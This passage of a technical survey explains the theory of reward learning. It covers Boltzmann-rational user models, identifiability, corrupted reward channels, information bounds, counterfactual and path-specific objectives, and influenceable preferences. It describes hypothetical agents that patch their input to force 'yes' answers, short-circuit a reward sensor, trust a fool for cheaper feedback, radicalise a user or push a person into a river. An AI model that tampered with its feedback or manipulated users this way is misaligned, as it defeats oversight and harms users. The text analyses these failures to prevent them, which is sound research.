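The formula treats mistakes as independent, but people often repeat the same mistake. For example, someone might want to go to bed on time but watch another episode every evening. If the two options differ in value by 1, an agent that starts with even odds and uses the formula with $\beta = 2$ will, after ten such evenings, assign odds of about 485 million to one that the person prefers the episode to the sleep. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) cites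 work by Evans and colleagues showing that repeated suboptimal actions mislead this kind of inference.

The formula also does not describe data that the agent has corrupted. Suppose the agent installs a patch that turns every answer it receives into "yes". Under a correct likelihood, the next "yes" would be uninformative, but the Boltzmann formula still gives it probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. After three patched answers, the agent is 99.8% sure that the user wants the rock.

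Whether this gives the agent a reason to install the patch depends on how the designer uses the formula. If the agent uses it both to interpret answers and to predict them, the agent expects "yes" only half the time, even after installing the patch. It values a question at 0.38 either way, so it has no motive to install or avoid the patch. If installing the patch saves a step, the agent will install it and then believe the answers. But if the formula only interprets answers, and a separate world model has learned that the patch always produces "yes", the agent expects 0.76 from a patched answer. It then has a motive to tamper, as Dewey's value learner can when its two probability distributions differ.

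Everitt and Hutter specify a likelihood, $P(D_{t+1} \mid \Theta^R_*, S_t, A_t)$, that depends on the state and the agent's action, so a designer can in principle use it to describe how each kind of tampering affects the data. This is difficult because the designer has to anticipate the ways a capable agent might corrupt its evidence.

### Safe by the agent's own beliefs

According to Claim 8, a direct learner's only possible incentive to influence user-provided data is to make the data more informative, as judged by the agent's own probability distribution. Data that are informative by that distribution may in fact be worthless, so direct learning is safe only relative to the agent's beliefs.

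The earlier grid with the expert and the fool, one diamond and one rock shows how this can go wrong. Suppose the agent believes that the fool, who approves of everything, is right about each object 90% of the time. It expects the fool to call half the objects good, and it expects those objects to be worth $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average. It therefore expects $\tfrac12 \cdot 0.8 = 0.4$ per object, or 0.8 from asking the fool, compared with 1.0 from asking the expert. If reaching the expert takes 0.3 more off the reward than reaching the fool, the agent expects only 0.7 from asking the expert, so it asks the fool.

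| Adviser | Reward the agent expects, less the extra cost | What it really earns on average, less the extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.0 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Fool | 0.8 | 0 |

The agent asks the fool, hears that both objects are good and brings them in. It hasn't tampered with anything, and it has chosen the best policy given its beliefs. Experience won't correct those beliefs. If the fool approved of ten objects in a row, the agent would have seen an outcome it had given a probability of about one in a thousand. But its beliefs include no other account of how the fool answers, so it could only conclude that all ten objects happened to be good.

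The 2019 version of Everitt and Hutter's paper describes a milder error, a likelihood that gives the expert and the fool equal credibility. The agent may then consult both and act on the average of their answers. A misjudged likelihood can also lead an agent to ignore a genuine correction from the user.

### Learning preferences and irrationality together

The agent cannot avoid these errors simply by learning from behaviour both what the user wants and how the user errs, because, as Armstrong and Mindermann show, behaviour alone does not determine both. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all of the person's biases. The observed policy is $\pi = p(R)$. They assume that the agent knows the environment and the person's policy perfectly, so a lack of data cannot explain the result.

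Their first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy. The proof is one line long. For any $\pi$, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and always outputs $\pi$, so $R$ could be anything. In Bayesian terms, the likelihood is

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\pi \mid R, p)\, P(p)$$

and it has no value until someone supplies $P(p)$, a prior over the ways in which people turn their goals into behaviour.

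Such results usually lose their force once one prefers simple explanations to complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is to show that this preference does not help here. They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest program that outputs them. Suppose we see someone carry diamonds to the goal area all day. Three explanations are always about as simple as any explanation can be:

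- The person has no preferences and simply follows this policy.
- The person gets a reward for each action the policy prescribes, and greedily takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and always takes the worst action available.

A short program can construct each of these explanations from the policy, and any complete explanation must contain enough information to produce the policy. If $(p, R)$ is the explanation we would accept, a person who wants the opposite, $-R$, and plans backwards fits equally well, and this description is only a few symbols longer. These results require a programming language in which such basic operations are short, because a language could otherwise be designed to give the right answer a one-character name.

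The authors also conjecture that the explanation we would accept is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's planner would have to include the sizes of such effects. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, and even for one person over time.

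Watching a person in more environments may not resolve this ambiguity when their rationality is unknown, because a backward planner with the opposite goals behaves identically in all of them. The better-known ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less of a problem. Adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, doesn't change which behaviour is best, so failing to tell such functions apart is harmless. When functions differ in ways that matter, watching an optimal person in enough different environments can tell them apart.

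Reward learning can still work despite this result, since people do work out what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these did not come from observation alone. The designer of a direct learner has to build such assumptions into the prior and likelihood from the start, though they may be modest, for instance that people rarely act against their own interests on purpose.

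### How wrong a model of the user can be

No realistic model of a person will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate ask whether a mostly accurate model leads to a mostly accurate reward function, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large one in the reward function. These errors in the model may be manageable in the first case but practically insurmountable in the second.

"Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning" studies three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a model in which the person maximises reward while keeping their actions as random as possible. For each, it gives necessary and sufficient conditions on how a person's policy may differ from the model before inference about the reward goes wrong. The conditions concern the models themselves, so they apply to every algorithm that uses one.

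Faulty inference can be defined in two ways. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) sorts reward functions into equivalence classes and calls an inference faulty if the inferred reward function is in the wrong class. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) instead measures the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one, which allows for small errors. The 2024 synthesis brings both approaches into one framework and also covers wrong parameter values and the transfer of a learned reward function to a new environment.

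A model of the user can be wrong about how people discount the future. Most methods assume exponential discounting, in which each further day of delay reduces value by the same factor. Behavioural research suggests that people are closer to hyperbolic discounters, for whom the first day of delay matters much more than a day added to a long wait. A person who prefers 10 diamonds today to 11 tomorrow may therefore prefer 11 diamonds in 31 days to 10 in 30. No single exponential rate fits both choices, so an agent that assumes exponential discounting has to treat one of them as a mistake or conclude that the person values diamonds differently on different dates. Most methods also assume that people are risk-neutral, which they often are not.

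Skalse and Abate report that Chan and colleagues tested many models of behaviour from psychology in 2021. They found that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward function, and that the errors shrink as the model improves. These findings support developing better models of people, but they do not establish when a model is good enough for a particular agent.

The designer also has to know which options the user had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), by Freedman and colleagues, studies agents that are wrong about this. Suppose a user values diamonds at 2 and rocks at 1, but brings a rock because the diamonds are behind a locked door. An agent that doesn't know about the door sees someone choose a rock over a diamond. If it starts with two equally probable hypotheses, the true values and the same values swapped, the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 2$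 makes it 88% sure that the user prefers rocks. But the choice isn't evidence of which the user prefers, because the user couldn't have chosen a diamond. Skalse and Abate note that Freedman and colleagues found such mistakes to be catastrophic in some cases.

### Corrupted rewards, and asking about other places

The observed reward is itself a kind of evidence about the intended reward, and a sensor fault or a hacked channel can corrupt it. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, investigate what an agent can still learn. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1, and a corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the observed reward:

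$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reports the maximum.

Everitt et al. measure performance by regret, the difference between the true reward an agent earns and what it could have earned had it known the true reward function and the corruption. Their no-free-lunch theorem states that if all reward and corruption functions are possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which each true reward $x$ becomes $1 - x$ and the corruption is adjusted so that the agent observes the same rewards. The agent behaves identically in both, so the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. Armstrong and Mindermann use the same argument to show that an agent that doesn't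 know how rational a person is can face half the maximum regret.

The theorem requires unrestricted corruption, so the authors then make the problem much easier. Some states are known to be free of corruption, at most $q$ of the others are corrupt, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and high true rewards are common. Even so, both a standard agent and one that uses the observed reward only as evidence about the true reward can suffer a regret per step of

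$$1 - \frac{1}{|S^{\text{risky}}|}$$

where $S^{\text{risky}}$ is the set of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states the regret is 0.99, almost the worst possible. Once the second agent has seen every observed reward, it settles on the state that seems best. But there is another possible world with the same observations, in which that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, and a state that looks bad is the best one. Since the agent can observe each state's reward only from within that state, it cannot tell the two worlds apart.

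The theorem concerns worst-case regret over a class of worlds, so it doesn't show that such an agent usually does badly. If the agent's prior is accurate, the misleading world is improbable and the agent does well on average. The theorem does show that treating reward as evidence offers no protection by itself.

As a remedy, Everitt and colleagues propose *decoupled* feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot can ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is any use. If at most $q$ states corrupt the feedback the agent receives in them, the agent can learn the true reward of every state, provided it can get information about each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states. In the second case, most of the reports must be right. If the agent can also always get from any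 state to any other, and it maximises expected true reward, its regret per step tends to zero.

In the world of rocks and diamonds, advisers standing on different tiles can provide such feedback. If at most one adviser is a fool and the rest are experts, three advisers are enough, because the majority report about any object is then true. With one expert and one fool, the agent learns the truth when they agree but not when they differ, unless it already knows which one is the expert.

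Everitt and colleagues judge that stories and careful human evaluations are the most promising sources, because people can describe almost any situation from almost anywhere. The assistance game does less well, since a person's action mainly provides information about states within easy reach. In their counterexample there are two states, and in the second the agent always sees the human take the same action. This fits two hypotheses equally well: the human likes the second state, or the human prefers the first and the agent's perception is faulty. If the agent considers faulty perception less likely, it stays in the second state forever, and suffers the maximum regret if its perception is in fact faulty. Going to the first state wouldn't give it more evidence, because the human's actions have no effect there.

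The conditions suit sensor errors better than human errors. A sensor may fail in one room and work in the next, but a user with a mistaken belief will repeat the mistake in every room, so taking the majority result across rooms will confirm it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that irrational behaviour and misjudged evaluations probably call for different assumptions.

If an agent cannot get such varied data, they suggest making it optimise less hard. A *quantilising* agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of seeking the state with the highest observed reward. Under the same simplifying assumptions, if at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, the agent's regret per step is at most about 0.06 with a suitable threshold. Because there are many good states and few corrupt ones, a random choice will probably miss the corrupt ones.

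### Attaching the reward to the right thing

So far we have assumed that the agent knows what a diamond is and is uncertain only about how much the user values it. This is reasonable in a gridworld, where a diamond is a label in the program. A physical robot learns its model of the world from camera images, and that model may contain nothing that corresponds to the user's idea of a diamond. Symbol grounding is the philosophical term for connecting a symbol to what it stands for. Armstrong and colleagues faced this problem when they had to define even "ask a parent" in terms of observations.

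In 2020 John Wentworth described a version of this difficulty that he called the pointers problem. People care about things that they infer and never observe directly. These things are part of a person's model of the world, and an AI's model may contain nothing that corresponds to them. For example, someone may want ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. If there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for this person.

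Suppose the user has so far approved of every diamond and rejected every rock. This data is equally likely whether the user wants real diamonds or things that look like diamonds, and the agent considers the two hypotheses equally probable. Fetching a diamond costs 0.7 and is worth 1 under both hypotheses, for a net gain of 0.3. Fetching a piece of cut glass costs 0.1 and is worth 1 only if the user wants things that look like diamonds, so its expected gain is $0.5 - 0.1 = 0.4$ and the agent brings the glass.

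Suppose the goal area contains something that only looks like diamonds, and the user, who can't tell the difference, approves. If the likelihood is based on what is really in the goal area, the agent treats this approval as evidence that the user wants the look of diamonds, and each further approval makes it more confident. If the likelihood is based on what the user believes is there, the agent can't learn from the approval whether the user wants real diamonds or only their look, because the user would have approved in either case. The designer therefore has to model the user's beliefs as well as goals, and connect those beliefs to the agent's own model of the world.

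More data of the same kind would not correct the first likelihood. A demonstration in which the user examines a stone under a magnifying glass and then throws it away might help, but only if the agent's model allows for the possibility that people examine things because they can be fooled.

### How much information a safe reward function needs

Even with a correct likelihood, the user can communicate only limited information about the reward. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a lower bound on how much information a designer must communicate to make a fixed reward function safe. The designer has a true reward function $r^*$ over outcomes and gives the agent a proxy $\hat r$. The agent then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy that maximises the proxy. The mutual information $\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r)$ measures,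 in bits, how much the proxy reveals about the true reward function, and a designer who sends a fixed-length message needs at least that many bits.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe relative to two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best average performance a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot following this policy falls over and lies there, useless but harmless. The *primordial value* $\overline V$ is what results when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. Such an agent might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They expect $\overline V$ to be close to zero and $V_0$ to be much higher. They choose a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between the two and call any performance below it catastrophic.

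Let $\bar\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case, and let $p_{\text{att}}$ be the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If the agent's average performance is to reach $V^\dagger$, then

$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r) \;\geq\; \frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\Big(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\Big\|\,\text{Bern}\big(\overline V + \bar\sigma/2\big)\Big)$$

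The second factor is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coins, which measures how different their probability distributions are. It grows as good outcomes become rarer, and corresponds roughly to the information needed to identify one good outcome. The first factor is there because the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be possible, and so needs a list of good outcomes long enough to include one that is.

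For example, if $V^\dagger$ is 0.5 and $\overline V + \bar\sigma/2$ is 0.01, the divergence is about 2.3 bits. If the agent can bring about any particular outcome in only one environment in a million, the bound is 2.3 million bits, or about 0.3 megabytes. The paper's own example involves much larger numbers. In it, a coding agent maintains software for an electricity grid, and an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. The theorem doesn't specify how rare good outcomes are or how hard they are to bring about, and how prohibitive the requirement is depends on both.

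The bound also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Real preferences violate this assumption. A second theorem allows outcomes within a group to share the same reward, and uses the attainability of whole groups instead of single outcomes. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes tend to be possible or impossible together. Both theorems further assume that the true reward function is independent of which outcome distributions the environment makes possible.

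At first sight, an agent that keeps a posterior over reward functions seems to escape, since it never commits to a single proxy. But if all its information about the user comes from one message $M$ at the start, maximising expected reward amounts to maximising the average

$$\hat r(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r^*(o) \mid M\right]$$

which is a fixed reward function like any other. It contains no more information than the message, so the bound applies. Uncertainty about the reward makes no difference if the agent cannot act to reduce it.

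The theorem does not apply to an agent that keeps updating its beliefs about the reward as it learns about the environment, because such an agent violates the condition that the proxy be connected with the environment only through $r^*$. The agent can also always choose the policy that achieves $V_0$, so if its beliefs are accurate, it does at least as well as $V_0$ on average, by the same reasoning that makes free information harmless to a direct learner. For instance, it might know that people have arranged the world partly to their liking, so that leaving things alone is usually tolerable. But this knowledge is a prior about how environments and preferences are related, and its accuracy again depends on the designer.

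An agent can also reduce the user's work by finding out which outcomes are possible and asking only about those. The user then needn't provide a list for every environment that might have existed. Marklund and colleagues suggest feedback during operation, active questions and learning from the environment as ways to reduce this work, but they leave the theory of continual updating to future work. They also propose restraining the agent, as quantilisation does. They prove that even a proxy with very little information can lead to results better than $V_0$, provided that the designer keeps the agent close enough to harmless default policies and that some of those defaults are at least sometimes better than others.

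How much the questions are worth depends on the likelihood. The agent that trusted the fool believed each of his verdicts carried about 0.53 bits of information about the object's value, but they carried none because he approves of everything.

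## Estimating the counterfactual and choosing the safe policy

A direct learner interprets everything the user says through a likelihood it cannot check. Everitt and Hutter think the counterfactual design avoids this difficulty. A counterfactual agent predicts an implemented reward function, which it can observe, so it can learn from experience how users change reward functions. If the causal mechanisms behind these changes are learnable and work the same way in the actual world and under the safe policy, the agent could estimate which reward function the safe policy would have produced, without a likelihood from the designer.

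Experience of this kind shows how users in general respond to different treatment. For example, an agent could question half its users in one way and half in another, and compare the results. But the counterfactual agent must work out how one particular user, who has already responded to its actions, would have responded if it had behaved differently.

### What experiments can settle

The standard tool for such problems is a structural causal model. It consists of observed variables, hidden variables with a probability distribution, and a function for each observed variable that computes it from the others. Once the hidden variables have definite values, the functions determine everything else. In an experiment, a researcher sets a variable $X$ to the value $x$ and records how often each value of $Y$ follows, which gives $P(Y_x)$. A counterfactual question adds evidence $e$ about what actually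 happened, and has the form $P(Y_x \mid e)$. Someone who knows the whole model can answer it in three steps:

1. Use $e$ to update the probabilities of the hidden variables.
2. Replace the function for $X$ with the constant $x$.
3. Compute $Y$ from the updated hidden variables.

Algorithm 5 follows the same steps, with the safe policy in place of $x$.

In practice nobody knows the whole model, and $e$ may conflict with $x$. For instance, no experiment can show how many patients who died after a treatment would have lived without it, because nobody can treat and not treat the same patient. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012; first published in 2007) gives a complete procedure for such questions. For any causal diagram without cycles, the procedure either expresses the counterfactual probability in terms of experimental data or shows that no amount of experimental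 data could determine it without further assumptions.

Some counterfactuals pass. Suppose that $x$ is a neutral question and $x'$ a leading one, and we want to know how the users who got the leading question would have answered the neutral one on average. With only two ways of asking, simple algebra is enough:

$$P(Y_x = y \mid x') = \frac{P(Y_x = y) - P(y, x)}{P(x')}$$

Every term on the right-hand side comes from an experiment or from ordinary records. The procedure fails once the evidence includes the user's answer to the leading question. The simplest untestable case is when $X$ directly affects $Y$ and we ask about the values of $Y$ under two settings of $X$ at once. The counterfactual agent faces this case whenever its behaviour can affect the user's update and it tries to infer one update from another.

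### One answer, two causal models

Suppose a user is equally likely to answer "diamonds" or "rocks", however the agent asks. A hidden coin flip for each user determines the answer. In the steady model, how the agent asks doesn't affect the user's answer, while in the reversing model, a leading question gets the opposite of the answer a neutral question would have got.

| Hidden coin | Steady model, neutral question | Steady model, leading question | Reversing model, neutral question | Reversing model, leading question |
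|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | diamonds | diamonds | diamonds | rocks |
| Tails | rocks | rocks | rocks | diamonds |

Every column contains each answer once. If an agent questions thousands of users and chooses the manner of questioning at random, it will hear each answer half the time under either model, so it cannot use any such experiment to distinguish the two models.

Suppose the agent asks one user a leading question and hears "diamonds". Under the steady model, the coin landed heads, so the user would also have answered "diamonds" to a neutral question. Under the reversing model, the coin landed tails, so the neutral answer would have been "rocks". If the safe policy is to ask neutrally and the user's answer sets the reward function, the agent should fill the goal area with diamonds under the steady model and with rocks under the reversing model. A mixture of the two kinds of user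 also fits the data. If a share $q$ of users is steady, the probability that this user would have said "diamonds" if asked neutrally is $q$, which can be any number from 0 to 1. Shpitser and Pearl use a similar pair of models in one of their proofs, where certain variables depend on $X$ in one model but not in the other.

Asking the same user twice, once in each manner, would help only if the coin stayed the same and the first question did not affect the second answer. But people remember what they just said and like to be consistent, so a user who gives the same answer twice may still be the reversing kind.

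The example shows that stable, learnable mechanisms are not enough for Everitt and Hutter's argument. Both models are stable, and the agent can learn everything about them that experiments can show. If the coin stands for what the user wants, choosing between the models means specifying a likelihood, which is the probability of each answer given what the user wants and how the question is asked. The counterfactual design leaves the designer less to specify, because a neutral answer is correct by definition and needs no interpretation. But the designer must still specify how the answers one person would give in different situations are related.

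If the agent actually follows the safe policy until the user has answered, it doesn't need such an assumption, because the answer it receives is the counterfactual answer. The difficulty begins when the agent departs from the safe policy and has to interpret later updates.

### Assumptions that would decide between the models

Several assumptions favour the steady model.

- The manner of asking does not affect the answer. The causal diagram then has no arrow from one to the other, which rules out the reversing model directly.
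- A leading question that suggests diamonds never turns an answer of "diamonds" into "rocks". This is a form of monotonicity. If it turned any "rocks" into "diamonds", leading questions would get "diamonds" more often than neutral ones. The rates are equal, so nobody's answer changes.
- The strength of the user's preference is a linear function of the manner of asking and the hidden factor. Shpitser and Pearl note that experiments can settle every counterfactual in a linear model. Here the averages are equal, so the coefficient on the manner of asking is zero. The reversing model isn't linear, because the effect of the question depends on the coin.

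The agent could also try to measure the hidden factor before asking, for example by reading a note in which the user recorded a preference. It could then compare the two ways of asking among users with the same note. This works only if the note reveals what the coin stands for.

*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) drops the assumption of a single causal model and calculates the range of answers that all compatible models allow. It considers every way in which outcomes could depend on actions. In the example this gives four kinds of user: those who always say "diamonds", those who always say "rocks", those who say "diamonds" only to a neutral question, and those who say "diamonds" only to a leading question. Experiments determine how many users give each answer to each question, but not how many users are of each kind. The smallest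 and largest possible shares give the bounds, which here are 0 and 1.

Bounds this wide are useless for planning, so Lally and her co-authors add two assumptions. Under *counterfactual stability*, an outcome changes to another one only if the new circumstances make the other outcome relatively more probable. Under *counterfactual monotonicity*, seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and a possible outcome that did not occur cannot become more likely. Stability alone decides the example, because the neutral question does not make "rocks" relatively more probable than the leading one did, so the user would still have said "diamonds". But applying stability here is a judgement about users, and it would be wrong for someone who resists suggestions on principle. Lally and her co-authors therefore let an expert remove either assumption where it does not apply.

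Their formulas require exact probabilities, which an agent learning from finite data does not have. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) therefore allows each probability to lie anywhere in an interval. This makes a large difference in the example. Suppose delivering a diamond is worth 1 if the user would have answered "diamonds" to a neutral question and −1 otherwise. The table gives the resulting ranges after a leading question and the answer "diamonds".

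| How often users say "diamonds" to each question | Added assumption | Probability that a neutral answer would have been "diamonds" | Worst-case value of delivering a diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 50% | None | 0 to 1 | −1 |
| Exactly 50% | Counterfactual stability | 1 | 1 |
| Somewhere from 40% to 60% | Stability and counterfactual monotonicity | 0.4 to 1 | −0.2 |
| Somewhere from 40% to 60% | Leading questions never turn "diamonds" into "rocks" | 0.67 to 1 | 0.33 |
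| Exactly 90% | None | 0.89 to 1 | 0.78 |

The second row is certain only if the two rates are exactly equal. If the neutral question makes "rocks" even slightly more common, stability no longer rules out a change of answer. The assumption about leading questions is less fragile, but it requires the designer to know which way a question pushes people.

The last row needs no causal assumption because nearly everyone gives the same answer. But it helps little with unusual users. When a user answers "rocks" to a leading question, as only one in ten does, the range is again 0 to 1. The agent therefore predicts the counterfactual answer badly for the users it most needs to learn from, although it does well for users whose wishes it could have guessed.

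An agent could plan for the worst case within such bounds. Lally and colleagues do this for ordinary decision processes with a known reward function, and compare their policies with ones that rely on a single popular causal model, Gumbel-max. In a gridworld with very unreliable movement, their policies had an average worst-case value of about −81, compared with −230 for the Gumbel-max policies. When their policies could not guarantee an improvement, they stayed close to the observed path. By the same logic, a cautious counterfactual agent would deliver nothing in the first and third rows, and would do better to ask neutrally from the start.

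### Candidates for the safe policy

Even a perfect estimate of the counterfactual helps only if the safe policy leads to a good reward function. Everitt and Hutter want the policy to influence the user's updates as little as possible, so that the resulting reward function indicates what a user would want without manipulation. But the user must also give the agent enough information, and an agent that avoids interacting with the user may learn nothing.

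Inaction is the simplest candidate for the safe policy. In the 2021 grid, an agent that stands still never reaches the user, so the initial reward function, which rewards rocks, stays in place and the counterfactual agent collects rocks. If we instead imagine that nobody switched the agent on, as in the envelope example, the user might have had no reason to write down any instructions.

Doing nothing can also be a drastic act. If a system steering a car suddenly stops steering, the passenger's instructions will be about the emergency, not the destination. If a household robot stands in the hall for a week, its owner may decide that it is broken, or reward it for any movement at all. Both people respond honestly, but to a strange situation that the safe policy created.

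A pure learning policy, which only asks and observes, would obtain more information. It has no incentive to favor any particular answer, but it may get answers in harmful ways, such as reading private letters or questioning the user all night. If this policy only defines the counterfactual, nobody is actually questioned all night, but the agent still adopts the reward function that an exhausted person would have approved. The designer can prevent this by fixing a short list of questions in advance, but then the wording may influence the answers, and the agent has to predict an interview that never takes place.

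Everitt and Hutter's example policy, going to the user and staying there, works well in the grid because one visit corrects both parameters. A real user who spends months beside an idle robot would never discover that it knocks over vases on the way to the goal area. The resulting reward function is outdated in that respect because it reflects what the user knew before the agent did anything. The robot's constant presence would also influence the user's feedback, since some people would say whatever made it leave.

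The designer must also decide when the counterfactual simulation begins. Algorithm 5 starts from the first state, so after a year of operation the simulated user has lived through a different year from the actual user and may ask for things that no longer exist in the actual world. Restarting the simulation from the present keeps it closer to reality, but it also includes the effects of any influence the agent has already had.

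### When preferences change

So far the user has had one fixed set of wishes, and influence has meant distorting the evidence about them. In reality an agent may change the wishes themselves. Micah Carroll and his co-authors model this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Their *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds to the usual state $s$ a cognitive state $\theta$, which covers everything that affects how the person evaluates events, including beliefs and emotions. Both can change with each action:

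$$T(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t)$$

Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$. If no single policy is best under every reachable reward function, the designer has to choose which of them should count.

Carroll and his co-authors compare eight objectives. In one of their examples, a recommender can show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates this at −100 at first, but it turns him into a believer who rates it at 100. In another, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants to be a poet but does not pursue it. His assistant could motivate him to do so, but he would then dislike the life, rating it at −10 per step. In the third, clickbait pleases users briefly and then makes them distrust the recommender.

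| Objective | How it judges what happens | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's reward function at each step | Turns Bob into a believer if the horizon is at least three steps |
| Final reward | By the person's last reward function | Rewards manipulation even more freely, since earlier objections no longer count |
| Initial reward | By the first reward function | Can lock in present views, or push Derek into a life he will hate |
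| Natural-shifts reward | By the reward functions the person would have had under inaction | Avoids locking in the first view, but can still push Derek, and gives up on improving preferences beyond their natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | By the reward function at each step, allowing only policies that leave the course of preferences as it would be under inaction | Prevents influence, but permits only inaction in most of the examples |
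| Myopic reward | By the present reward function, for one step only | Chooses clickbait, and loses the ability to plan |
| Privileged reward | By one reward function that the designer declares correct | Requires a contestable moral choice, and can still move the person away from that function |
| Unambiguous improvement (ParetoUD) | By every reachable reward function, each of which must rate the policy at least as high as inaction | Harms no version of the person, but often leaves only inaction |

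The first finding extends beyond Bob's case. The authors prove a version of it for processes with two reward functions and an irreversible change from one to the other. If the change allows a higher long-run average reward than any policy that avoids it can achieve, the real-time objective favours causing the change once the horizon is long enough.

The natural-shifts objective is closest to a counterfactual reward function, with inaction as the safe policy. It maximises

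$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})\right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ always does nothing. Suppose a user now values rocks at 1, and each week, if left alone, has a 20% chance of coming to value them permanently at −1. After five weeks the probability that the user still likes rocks is $0.8^5$, or about 0.33, so the objective values a rock delivered then at $0.33 - 0.67 = -0.34$. Flattery that kept the user fond of rocks would not raise this figure, and the agent has no reason to use it for that purpose.

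The formula averages over everything that might have happened to the user's taste, so the figure stays at −0.34 even if the agent learns in week five that this user still likes rocks. Experiments can determine this average because it does not depend on how one person's actual and counterfactual tastes are related. Adjusting the figure for what the agent learned about this user would bring back the problem of the steady and reversing models.

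As Derek's case shows, an agent can still influence preferences after it has lost any motive to change them for their own sake. Left alone, Derek would keep his ambition, so the natural-shifts objective scores every outcome by that ambition and favours a life of poetry. His dislike of that life is a side effect that the objective doesn't include. The counterfactual design would lead to the same result.

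### Ignoring effects through the user's mind

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises the idea of scoring an action while ignoring its effects through a sensitive variable. It divides the state into an ordinary part $S$ and a *delicate* part $Z$, such as a person's political views. It is hard to specify a reward for a delicate part, and deliberate action can easily do harm through it.

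The path-specific objective for an action $a$ is the total reward that would follow if $S$ responded to $a$ while $Z$ developed as it would have after a default action $\bar a$. The agent's choice therefore cannot affect its objective through $Z$. Counterfactual reward functions are one special case, in which $Z$ is the implemented reward function. Current-reward optimisation is another, in which $Z$ keeps its present value.

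Farquhar and his co-authors suggest three ways of estimating how $Z$ would have developed. A *policy baseline* simulates a default policy that the designer trusts. A *state baseline* applies a rule for how $Z$ usually changes. A *fixed state* assumes $Z$ does not change. The policy baseline is the most principled, but it requires a good simulation of the whole system.

The identification problem also arises here because the objective combines the actual action with a value of $Z$ from another course of events. Experiments cannot determine such quantities, except for effects over a single time step. *Nested Counterfactual Identification from Arbitrary Surrogate Experiments* (2021) provides a complete algorithm for determining which nested counterfactuals can be identified from a given set of observations and experiments. Where these are not enough, further assumptions can make the quantities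 identifiable, and the designer can build those assumptions into a simulator.

According to Farquhar and colleagues, even a wrong estimate removes the incentive to tamper, provided the estimate does not depend on anything the action affects. An agent that badly forecasts the user's opinions may recommend unsuitable articles, but it gains nothing by changing those opinions. Errors in the counterfactual design's two causal models can therefore give the agent the wrong goal, but not a motive to tamper.

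In the first experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing in the short route, and the agent can push them into the river. The person's position is the delicate state. A standard agent pushes the person and earns 10. The path-specific agent, with a fixed-state baseline, evaluates the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it takes the long route. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes pushed the person in by accident. It then took the short route, because the next evaluation started from the person's new position. Starting the counterfactual from the present therefore has a benefit and a drawback, since the agent adapts to whatever has happened, including the effects of its own actions.

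The second experiment simulated a recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. The recommender earned reward for clicks, users who clicked became more active, and users grew more interested in whatever they saw. The researchers treated preferences as delicate and loyalty to the platform as ordinary. All three baselines slowed the drift in preferences, with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. The policy baseline, which simulated random recommendations, did slightly better than the other two.

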